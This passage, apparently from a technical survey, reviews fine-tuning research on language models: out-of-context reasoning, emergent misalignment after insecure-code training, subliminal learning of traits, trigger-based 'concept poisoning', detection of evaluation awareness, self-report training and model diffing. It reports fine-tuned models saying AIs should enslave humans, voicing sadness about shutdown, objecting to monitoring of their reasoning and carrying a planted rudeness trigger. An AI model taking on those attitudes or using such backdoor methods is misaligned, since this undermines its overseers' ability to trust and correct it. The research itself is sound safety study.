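The researchers tried to rule out easier ways for the models to find the right name. A model that learned City 50337 was just across the Channel from London could have guessed Paris with little knowledge of geography, so every reference city was at least 2,000 km away. Noise in the distances kept the models from matching them to memorized figures. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers measured how often the models gave a city's name when asked about another city's code. With five cities, a model that picked one of the five at random would be right 20% of the time.

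The fine-tuned models might also have recalled their training examples when asked, and only then worked out the location. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, and did not let it reason in writing. It essentially failed to work out the locations, so the fine-tuned models had probably done so during training. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned models had seen thousands of examples, but increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little difference.

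The models could estimate distances from City 50337 to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km, but they did worse on cities within 2,000 km, including Paris itself. This fits poorly with the idea that they had simply learned that City 50337 is Paris, since anyone who knew that would put the distance to Paris at 0 km. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any in their training data. Whatever the reason, the link between the code and Paris worked better for some questions than for others.

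A failure on this test also wouldn't show that the model lacks the concept. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tried the same task on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model. The model almost never identified the city when they trained LoRA additions in every layer, but it sometimes did when they trained an addition in just one of the middle layers. A customer of a fine-tuning service can't choose the layers, so she can't check whether a different choice would have worked.

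### The discovery of emergent misalignment

Unlike Treutlein and colleagues, who knew what connection they were looking for, Jan Betley and colleagues found one by accident, in an experiment they reported in February 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples of insecure code, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. In each example, a user who seems to be a novice asks for some simple Python code, and the assistant supplies code that has a security hole without warning the user.

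Owain Evans (2025), one of the researchers, says in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* that they asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o neutral questions unrelated to code. Asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. It also expressed admiration for Nazis and gave dangerous advice. Broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data is called emergent misalignment.

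The model often gave normal answers. On eight questions that the researchers had selected because the answers were interesting, 20% of its answers were misaligned. On 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the figure was 6% (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). The lower figure is the better estimate of how far the behavior spreads, because selecting questions after seeing the answers inflates the rate.

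Betley and colleagues trained several other models to exclude simpler explanations. One was trained on the same requests with secure answers and showed no misalignment, so the cause was not simply that fine-tuning on code weakens safety training. Another was trained on the same insecure answers, but the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. It showed almost no misalignment either, so the security holes alone did not explain the result. A third was trained to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model mostly refused such requests, so its misalignment was not just a greater willingness to comply with them.

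Evans's explanation is that an aligned assistant is unlikely to slip a security hole into a beginner's code and a malicious one is more likely to, so training on each example makes the assistant slightly more malicious. The model could have fit the data by becoming malicious only when writing code, but the data contained no examples of good behavior elsewhere to keep the change confined to code.

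The effect is much less reliable in open-weight models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on secure and on insecure code, twice each, and counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure version gave significantly worse answers than the secure one. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard both times. Three other models met it once. Researchers therefore have to establish the link between insecure code and general malice for each model.

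Generalization also depends on how researchers train the model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the performance on insecure code. The open-weight models that became misaligned learned an average of 93% of the coding task before a significant difference in misalignment appeared. Models can learn to write insecure code with little change in their general behavior. Evans reported that the insecure and secure models began to diverge very early in training. The two findings can be consistent because he was tracking small changes in the probability of misaligned answers, which may not show up as a significant difference in a sample of several hundred answers.

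### Other unexpected links in GPT-4.1

Evans and his colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 was more prone to emergent misalignment than GPT-4o, and that harmless data could have large effects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier dataset of 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. The answers identify Hitler only in combination. The 90 questions shared an unusual answer format, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples that did not use it.

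After training, GPT-4.1 still identified as ChatGPT in ordinary conversation. When a prompt in the unusual format asked for the model's name, 31% of its answers contained "Hitler". In the same format, 11% of its answers to the emergent misalignment questions were misaligned. The model must have inferred a person from scattered facts, as GPT-3.5 had inferred a city, and then adopted attitudes that the 90 answers had not expressed.

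*Consciousness Cluster* trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short examples of an AI saying that it is conscious and has feelings. It then tested the model for 20 preferences that the examples did not mention. The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and said that it deserved moral consideration. To check that the shift did not come from learning just any new claim about itself, the study compared the model with others trained to say that they were not conscious or that they were toasters. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted in the same directions, but less.

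The researchers also prompted the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious. This changed its stated preferences in generally the same directions, but much more strongly. GPT-4.1 must have associated consciousness with these preferences before it was fine-tuned on the 600 examples. Prompting is an easy way to check whether fine-tuning used an existing link or created a new one, and it requires only ordinary queries.

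### Comparing explanations with a likelihood ratio

The role of the control datasets becomes clearer with some probability theory. Let *A* and *B* be two explanations of a result. Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = prior odds × *P*(result | *A*) / *P*(result | *B*)

The prior odds are how likely *A* is compared with *B* before the experiment, and the posterior odds are the same comparison after it. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result was under each explanation. The posterior odds don't depend on how surprising the result was overall.

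Let *A* be the hypothesis that training on insecure code makes the assistant more malicious in general, and *B* the hypothesis that fine-tuning on any code weakens safety training. Suppose a researcher initially thinks *B* is four times as likely as *A*, so the odds of *A* to *B* are 1 to 4. She fine-tunes GPT-4o on insecure code and gets misaligned answers. If this result had a 60% probability under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds are still 1 to 4. The result may be alarming, but it doesn't favor *A* over *B*. Asking the same model a thousand more questions won't help distinguish the hypotheses if they predict the same answers.

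The secure-code model can distinguish *A* from *B*. If training on insecure code caused misalignment by wearing away safety training, training on secure code should do the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the secure-code model has a 90% chance of staying aligned under *A* and only a 10% chance under *B*. It stays aligned, so the likelihood ratio is 9, and the odds of malice rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%. This multiplication is valid only if the probabilities for the second result are conditional on the first.

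Dubiński and colleagues have since weakened the evidence from the educational control, which originally seemed about as strong. They trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and confirmed that it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they added a note resembling the training prompts, which said the answer was for a class and for legitimate purposes only, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. In GPT-4o, the educational data had hardly any such effect.

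Let *B* be the hypothesis that the security holes cause the misalignment regardless of intent. A researcher who expected any misalignment to appear on the standard questions might have given a clean result on them a probability of 10% under *B* and 90% under *A*, a ratio of 9. Once she knows that misalignment can stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data, she might raise the 10% to 45%. The ratio then falls to 2, so the control still favors malice, but much less strongly.

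Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time when they told it in a system prompt to write its answers as Python strings. A researcher who tested only the standard questions would have missed extensive misalignment and concluded that the behavior had not spread.

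Similarity between the training data and the test questions may explain much of the pattern. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that presenting the same harmful content as code instead of advice roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With access to the models' activations, they could also predict which questions would get the most harmful answers, based on how close each question was to the training data. They argue that the model does not switch to an evil persona. Their results are good evidence against a complete switch, which should affect all questions about equally, but weaker evidence against Evans's version, since he had already reported more misalignment on questions that resembled the training examples.

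The likelihoods are the hardest part to justify. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to read datasets and predict which behavior each would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing, and a frontier language model was right in 86%. If experts can barely predict what a dataset will do, they have little basis for saying that a concept made a result 90% likely. Researchers can also easily think of a suitable concept after seeing the result. They can reduce this problem by writing down what each explanation predicts before they train the model.

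Selection is another difficulty. Ye and colleagues automated the search for ordinary-looking data with unexpected effects and collected 6,575 datasets for eight behaviors, including resistance to shutdown. Someone who searches this widely will find data on some innocent topic that produces almost any chosen behavior, so one striking example is weak evidence that the model has a natural concept covering both the topic and the behavior.

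### Traits that pass through numbers

In all of these cases, the meaning of the training data gives some clue to the link. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a different effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to owls and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then tends to name the owl as its favorite animal. The preference generally did not pass on when Cloud and colleagues used a student with different starting weights.

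A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher and a student network each have two weights, *a* and *b*, which start at 0. Each network's output for numbers is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *a*. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *a* to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student is then trained only to match that number output. Both weights affect the output equally, so gradient descent raises each to 0.5. The student's liking for owls is now 0.5, although its training never involved owls. In a different network, the number output might still be *a* + *b* while the liking for owls depends on a separate weight, *c*. Training that network on the same numbers would not change its liking for owls.

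Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for a student and teacher with the same starting weights. Let *Δ* be the small weight change that turned the original model into the teacher, and let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *JΔ*. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by *ηJᵀJΔ*, where *η* is the learning rate. The dot product of this change with *Δ* is *η*|*JΔ*|², which can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. The guarantee no longer holds for a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different.

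With subliminal learning, fine-tuning results can therefore support a claim about weights. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one closed model on the numbers generated by another. If the fine-tuned model acquires a strong preference for owls, the two models probably have similar weights, for example because one company built both from the same base model. The researcher would not learn the weights themselves, but she would have evidence of a common origin that ordinary queries might not provide.

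### Transfer between different models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that teacher and student do not strictly need a shared starting point for a preference to transfer. The experiments used small open-weight Pythia models, including versions that differed in initial weights, pretraining data order, or both. Students were trained on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and control students on numbers from teachers without the preference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any control, and the median increase among these was 35.3 percentage points. When both the initial weights and the data order differed, 19% of students beat every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Some transfer also occurred between Pythia models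 of different sizes, and between Pythia and OLMo, another model family.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap between larger chat models. A Qwen student and a Llama student were fine-tuned on the same million number sequences, written by a cat-loving copy of the Qwen model. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

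These results weaken the inference from transfer to similar weights, but the size of the effect is still highly informative. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, if the two kinds of pair were equally common, a student that beat every control was about five times as likely to come from a same-model pair as from a pair that differed in both respects. An increase of more than 35 points was much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of more than 50. About 49% of same-model students had one, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. Nobody knows whether these ratios hold for large commercial models. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the students' general command of language.

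Sharing initial weights is not enough to produce a strong effect either. When two Pythia models had the same initial weights but saw their pretraining data in a different order, the median increase among students that beat every control was only 6 points. So a large effect is better evidence that the teacher and student had similar weights at the end of pretraining than that they started with the same weights.

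A failure to transfer is much less informative. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different stages of the same model's pretraining and found that some stages made good teachers but poor students, or the reverse, so two closely related models could show little transfer. Transfer also depends on the optimizer, which fine-tuning services hide. Blank and colleagues could not produce the effect with plain gradient descent, but Tang and colleagues could after raising the learning rate.

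Transfer between different models was stronger when Tang and colleagues trained the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token, not just on text. Models from different families then often passed on a preference as effectively as identical models did. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so the data are not really unrelated to the trait. When the researchers used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed animal names from them, almost none of the preference passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. These results have little bearing on an ordinary fine-tuning service, where customers supply text.

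*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reviews several studies in which ordinary language also carried traits between model families more easily than numbers did. Many of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found with a small Qwen model affected models from other families too. A text about gardening or business can contain a tone or an attitude that any competent model picks up. Transfer through such text is therefore poor evidence that two models share an origin, and numbers are a better test.

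### What the answers leave open about the mechanism

Most of these experiments are evidence that a model links certain things. GPT-3.5 linked a set of distances to Paris and its food, and GPT-4o linked insecure code to hostility toward humans. The controls can strongly support the claim that such a link exists, but they are not designed to test how it works.

At least two mechanisms could explain the model's answers about the hidden city. Training might have connected the code "City 50337" to the model's existing representation of Paris, so that any question about the code drew on everything the model knew about the city. Or it might have stored a position for the code, which the model compared with the positions of known cities whenever someone asked for a name or a local dish. Either mechanism would lead the model to answer "Paris" and name French food. If both give every answer the same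 probability, the answers can't favor either one.

Like the flattery experiment, emergent misalignment doesn't show whether training strengthened one general representation (here, of malice) or many separate habits, such as praising dictators and giving dangerous advice. A control dataset can distinguish these two mechanisms only if they would respond to it differently. For example, a researcher might train the model to stop praising dictators and check whether it also stops giving dangerous advice. But separate habits could also weaken together if the new training affected all of them, so she would need to know in advance how each mechanism responds to training.

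Researchers with weight access have traced several of these effects to something close to a single steering vector. Wang and colleagues did this for out-of-context reasoning, and Blank and colleagues did it for subliminal learning. They had to read and change activations to do so.

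## Training a model to signal or describe its own state

Customers of a fine-tuning service can't run a probe on a model's activations, but they can train the model to produce a visible sign whenever some concept is present, or to answer questions about its own tendencies. They might hope to learn from the output what a probe would have found in the activations. Unlike probing, however, this training changes the model they are trying to study.

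### Linking a token to a concept

In *Concept Poisoning*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues tried to get OpenAI's models to signal their own state. They first fine-tune a model on text that links an arbitrary token, which they call the poison, with a concept they want to track. They then give it new prompts and record the probability that it starts its answer with that token. A high probability suggests that the model has registered the concept.

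An indirect sign has an advantage over a direct question because a deceptive model has a reason to lie when asked whether it is misaligned. If its training data had subtly associated friendly AIs with green and hostile ones with blue, it might not recognize that naming a favorite color reveals the same information. Betley and colleagues add that a poisoned model may succeed where a probe fails, because most probes are linear, while a poisoned model can use everything it has learned about language.

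To test the method on a model with a tendency they could check, the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on 2,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. Half of the questions contained a trigger, the word FRIDGE in angle brackets, and had rude answers, while the rest had normal answers. Afterwards the model was reliably rude when the trigger appeared and polite otherwise. In a second round of training, it learned to begin its answer with "TT" whenever the text in the prompt was rude, whatever the task. For example, if a user asked for the number of sentences in a sneering review of an entertainment district, the right answer was "TT" followed by the count. This second dataset contained neither the trigger nor any rude answers.

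The researchers then asked 100 factual questions on other subjects, with and without the trigger. The trigger made "TT" more likely before the model had written anything rude. The probability of "TT" predicted rudeness with an AUC of 0.787, meaning that a randomly chosen rude case had a higher value than a randomly chosen polite one 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability did not rise in a control model that had learned to use "TT" for excessive enthusiasm, so the rise was not just a reaction to an odd prompt.

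It is less clear what "TT" was tracking. The model may have formed something like a plan to be rude, or only associated the trigger with rude text, since the two always appeared together in training. The researchers also didn't compare the method with simpler ones. They noticed the model was more likely to open with "Look" or "Yeah" when it was about to be rude, so someone who watched for those words might have predicted the rudeness without any poison.

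### Detecting whether a model recognizes a test

Betley and colleagues were especially interested in evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. Asking a model directly whether it is being tested may suggest a test, so they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to start its answer with "esk" when a prompt discussed the evaluation of AI systems, and with "elm" when it discussed deployment, meaning ordinary use. They left typical test questions and user requests out of the training data, because these would have taught the model the researchers' own idea of how tests differ from ordinary use.

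The researchers then gave the model prompts from standard datasets, including science exams and real user conversations, and subtracted the probability of "esk" from that of "elm". With a tuned cutoff, this difference classified about 65% of the prompts correctly, according to the researchers' own labels for the datasets. When they trained another model with the meanings of the two tokens swapped, accuracy fell to 50%.

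The likely reason is that GPT-4.1 already favored "esk" over "elm" on some of the test questions before any poisoning. Suppose it favors "esk" by 1 unit on a log scale for a math question, and training adds 0.2 to whichever token means "evaluation". In the original arrangement, "esk" means evaluation and leads by 1.2, so the model seems to clearly recognize a test. In the swapped arrangement, "elm" means evaluation but "esk" still leads by 0.8, so the model seems to treat the same question as ordinary use. Averaging the two scores for evaluation, 1.2 and −0.8, cancels the earlier preference and leaves the 0.2 from training. This works only if both models learned the link equally well, but with a single arrangement a researcher can't separate training's effect from the earlier preference.

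Betley and colleagues have stopped working on the method. Their results outside toy settings were weak, they had no good deceptive model to test a lie detector on, and the range of possible tokens and datasets was too large to search easily. They also had some success detecting evaluation awareness without training, by comparing the tiny probabilities of words such as "evaluation" and "deployment" at the start of an answer.

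Their most important objection, which applies well beyond this method, is that poisoning changes the model, so an apparent sign of evaluation awareness may come from the poisoning and not from the original model. They ran into this when they put the tokens into prompts to try to make the model treat a test as ordinary use. The fine-tuned model was more likely than the original to say that it was in an evaluation, whichever token they used. They were not surprised, since much of its training data was about evaluations.

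Such side effects are hard to spot when nobody knows the right answer. In another experiment, the researchers built a lie detector from color words and asked a model whether it knew how to build a bomb. The model answered no, and the detector rated the answer as truthful, although people can often get dangerous information out of such models with clever prompts. The model may be unable to retrieve the information when asked that way, or the detector may have failed.

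### Models that describe what they have learned

A researcher can also ask a model to describe itself in plain words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky decisions. The models called themselves risk-seeking when asked how they chose between lotteries. Plunkett and colleagues later trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options according to randomly generated weights on the options' attributes, and the models could then report those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

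In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk experiment on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model. In one prompt, they told the model it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way and asked it to name that way in one word. On their test questions, all the answers fit the trained behavior, compared with 82% to 85% for a model that wrote insecure code and 56% to 72% for models that tried to manipulate a user into saying a particular word. A very small LoRA adapter or a single steering vector was enough for this.

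*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats the risk result as evidence that models have access to their own internals. A more modest explanation is that the model may have inferred the word "risky" from the many risky choices in its training data, much as GPT-3.5 inferred Paris from many distances. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn to report even random habits. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 prompts to produce one of 50 random labels as its first or second word. It then got better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question that was not in the training data. In their view, the model had learned to treat the answer to a prompt as the answer to a question about that prompt.

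Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether a model's self-descriptions change when the model is fine-tuned again. They made three sizes of GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning them on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, and then fine-tuned them on correct versions of the same data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first fine-tuning and fell to 0.19 after the second. Across 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

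Self-ratings and measured harmfulness agreed poorly after the second round. In the trivia models, self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, but measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, mostly because the two smaller models stayed harmful. The measured score counts the worst of ten answers to each prompt, so the two scales are not strictly comparable. Still, someone who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the small models much safer than they were. A misaligned model may also call itself evil only because it tends to say hostile things. A researcher could check this by asking the same model whether other AI systems are evil.

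Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found that a model's self-description and behavior can change independently. They added steering vectors to four open-weight models and measured how the models described their attitude to risk and how much risk they took in two games. Vectors built from descriptions of personality changed the self-descriptions in 31 of 40 tests and the behavior in none. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed the behavior in all 16 tests, with weak and inconsistent effects on self-description. Combining vectors could push a model's self-description and behavior in opposite directions. Fine-tuning on risky choices seems to change both together, but a customer can't assume that other training will do the same.

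A model's failure to describe itself is also hard to interpret. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compared checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter model during training on the randomly generated preferences of fictional characters. By the later checkpoint, the model's score on the task had improved only modestly, to 0.92, but the faithfulness of its self-reports had jumped to 0.83 without any training in self-report. A customer who stopped at the earlier checkpoint might have concluded from the poor self-reports that the model had not learned the preferences, even though it was already acting on them.

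### Training a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behavior, partly through fine-tuning services. They recorded a model's answers to many prompts, then trained it to predict properties of those answers, such as the second word. They defined introspection as knowledge that comes from a model's internal states and that the model could not have derived from its training data. To test for it, they trained a second model to predict the first model's behavior from the same records. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which they took as evidence of privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The first model also continued to predict itself well after they deliberately changed its behavior, but the method failed on longer outputs.

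Later results conflict. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reported that models learned to explain their own internal procedures better than other models, even more capable ones, learned to explain them. On the benchmark of Naphade and colleagues, which involves no fine-tuning, models on average predicted themselves better than their peers predicted them. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, neither did better on itself than the other model did after training on the same data.

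Even if a model were clearly better than another model at predicting its own behavior, that would not settle whether it can examine its own internal state. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, and that either difference alone could make one of them better at predicting itself. For example, a model that often starts its answers with an unusual word may also readily produce that word when it has to guess one.

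### How the training moves its target

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) is the most thorough test of self-prediction so far. It first tests how well 12 models predict their own behavior without special training, using nine evaluations of behavior such as flattery and lying. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behavior. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but when the models saw the same questions and were asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The models seem to have drawn mainly on general knowledge of AI assistants, with a bias in their own favor, since they predicted lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for a generic agent.

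Blandfort and Pawar then trained each of four models on records of its own behavior to predict its bias toward answering "yes". They chose this bias because it varies a lot between models, so general knowledge would be of little help in predicting it. They measured it by how much more often a model affirms a behavior when "yes" is the affirmative answer than when "no" is. After training, all four models predicted their bias better on new topics, but the training had also changed the bias itself.

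Scoring such predictions against the original measurements therefore compares the trained model's self-description with its behavior before training. This can overstate or understate how accurately the model predicts its current behavior. The trained Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its behavior before training and 0.85 with its behavior afterwards. For Llama-3.3-70B, whose behavior changed the most, the figures were 0.74 and 0.93. These correlations suggest that the trained Qwen describes the model it used to be more than the trained Llama does, although Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama partly does this.

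Comparing a model's predictions with its new behavior can still overstate its self-knowledge. If fine-tuning makes a model behave more like other AI assistants, any general description of AI assistants will fit it better, so its self-descriptions will become more accurate even if it has learned nothing about itself in particular. To control for this, Blandfort and Pawar also predicted each model's behavior from the average behavior of other models. On a test of discrimination, the correlation for Llama's self-reports rose by 0.22, while the correlation for the predictions from other models rose by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 can count as a gain in self-knowledge. When they trained Llama by the method of Binder and colleagues, almost no gain remained after this subtraction.

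That method achieved its immediate aim, raising Llama's accuracy in predicting properties of single answers from 46% to 74%. But the correlation between its self-reports and its general tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the activations behind an answer already contain properties of that answer, so training only has to connect them to the output. A tendency across many situations may not be present in any single computation, in which case the model can only memorize facts about it. Probing an open-weight model would test this hypothesis directly.

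### Reducing the effect of the measurement

The general problem is easy to write down. Let *s* be the property of the original model that a researcher wants to know, *s′* the same property after training, and *r* the trained model's report of it. Her error is

*r* − *s* = (*r* − *s′*) + (*s′* − *s*)

where the first term is the report's error about the trained model and the second is the drift. Suppose GPT-4.1 praises 40% of bad poems, and after self-prediction training it gives a figure of 38%. This looks accurate. But if the trained model now praises only 25%, the report is 13 points too high, and a drift of 15 points in the other direction has hidden the mistake.

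Customers can use ordinary queries to measure the behavior again after training, which shows how accurate the self-report is and how much training changed the behavior. But if they can measure the behavior, they could have measured it in the original model without a self-report. Self-reports would be most valuable in situations customers can't test, where they have to assume that training changed the behavior no more than it did elsewhere. Evaluation awareness is even harder to check, because nobody has an independent record of which prompts GPT-4.1 took for tests.

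Training a second model on a control concept, such as enthusiasm instead of rudeness, helps rule out effects that any training of this type would produce. Swapping the labels "elm" and "esk" reveals a preference for one of the tokens. Neither check can show that the original model already made the distinction, because every model compared has had similar training.

It may also be possible to limit the drift. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affected its answers to multiple-choice questions. The training explanations described the original model, and a penalty discouraged the new model from changing its answers. Its behavior still drifted somewhat, but when the old and new behavior called for different explanations, it favored the one that fit its new behavior 79% of the time. When trained without the penalty, the model gave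 explanations that fit the original model's behavior better than its own.

A customer can imitate this penalty, although services don't offer it as a setting. It is the KL divergence between the original model's distribution over answers, *p*₀, and the new model's, *p*:

KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*) = E[−log *p*(*y*)] − E[−log *p*₀(*y*)]

Both averages are over answers *y* from the original model. Training can't change the second, and the first is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on those answers, so she can mix them into her data. She has less control over the other conditions. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, the effect was absent at ranks of 80 and below. With full fine-tuning, it was absent at the lowest learning rate they tried.

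An accurate report may still not depend on the state it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning to report an internal signal led the model to produce the report without using the signal, which the paper calls causal bypass. Intervening on the model during training fixed this. Guo and colleagues tested for a real connection by copying activations from one prompt to another. The effects on the model's answers and on its explanations correlated at 0.89 when it was trained with the penalty and at 0.53 when it was trained without it. A customer of a fine-tuning service could train both models and compare their explanations with their behavior, but she couldn't copy activations between prompts.

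## Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

A researcher with weight access can use model diffing to find out what fine-tuning changed, without relying on the model's own report. No behavioral test shows this as directly. If she trains an open-weight model on the 300 tax dialogues, the difference between the old and new weights consists of millions of numbers, and nobody can identify flattery by reading them. Most diffing methods therefore run both models on the same text and compare their activations, which researchers have better tools for interpreting.

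### Reading the average difference

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a simple method called the Activation Difference Lens. They take 10,000 passages of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning data and run both models on the first five tokens of each. At a layer halfway through the network, they subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all the passages:

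*δⱼ* = average of (*hⱼ* in the fine-tuned model − *hⱼ* in the original model)

Here *j* is the position of the token, so the method produces five vectors.

Averaging removes most of what varies between passages. Suppose the difference on each passage is a constant vector *c* plus a random part ten times as large. The average of 10,000 independent random parts is about 100 times smaller than a single one, or a tenth of the size of *c*, so the overall average is close to *c*. The method can therefore detect something that fine-tuning added to the model's processing of every text. It will mostly miss a change that appears only on certain prompts, because the other passages dilute it.

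The researchers turn a vector into words with a prompt that repeats arbitrary words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. They replace the activation at the question mark with the vector and record which tokens the model predicts next. Because the earlier examples all repeat a word, the model tends to name whatever the vector encodes. The researchers also steer the fine-tuned model with the vector while it answers unrelated requests, using the highest strength that keeps the text coherent.

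One of their models was a copy of Qwen2.5 7B that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. Its training data consisted of number sequences, so someone inspecting the data would have seen no mention of cats. The ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer mentioned "cozy cat coffee".

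### The test on 33 models

Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested the method on 33 models with planted behaviors, built from open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Another six had learned a game in which they hint at a secret word, and the remaining one had learned a preference for cats.

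An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned. It received the token readings and some steered answers, and could send up to five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. For comparison, an agent without the readings received ordinary answers and could send up to 50 prompts. A grading model that was given the correct answers scored the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a description needed the right topic to score 2 and specific claims from the documents to score higher.

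With the readings, the agent scored at least 2 for 91% of the models and at least 4 for 30%. Without them, it did so for 39% and 1%. The readings therefore made it more than twice as likely to identify the broad aim and about 30 times as likely to identify details. The factor of 30 is imprecise because 1% of the 165 runs (five per model) is only one or two. But the advantage is clear, and even an agent that had the readings but could not send prompts reached 82% and 24%.

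This experiment compares weight access with queries, not with fine-tuning-only access. The agent without readings could chat with both models but couldn't train either. Further training might have helped it, since a few demonstrations were often enough to bring out the abilities of password-locked models. The results don't show how much of the gap this would have closed.

The agent's task also differs from that of most customers of a fine-tuning service. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on tax dialogues knows what the data contained and wants to know how the training changed the model's internals. She would be in the agent's position if she wanted to find out what OpenAI's later training had added to GPT-4.1, but she would then need the version from before that training, which she can't even query.

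### One set of features for two models

An average over unrelated text is a poor way to find a change that depends on the prompt. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a tool that can find such changes. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. Both models read the same text, and for each token the crosscoder computes a single list of coefficients *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds each model's activation from the same coefficients, but with separate directions for each model:

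original activation ≈ *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂ + …

fine-tuned activation ≈ *f*₁*b*₁ + *f*₂*b*₂ + …

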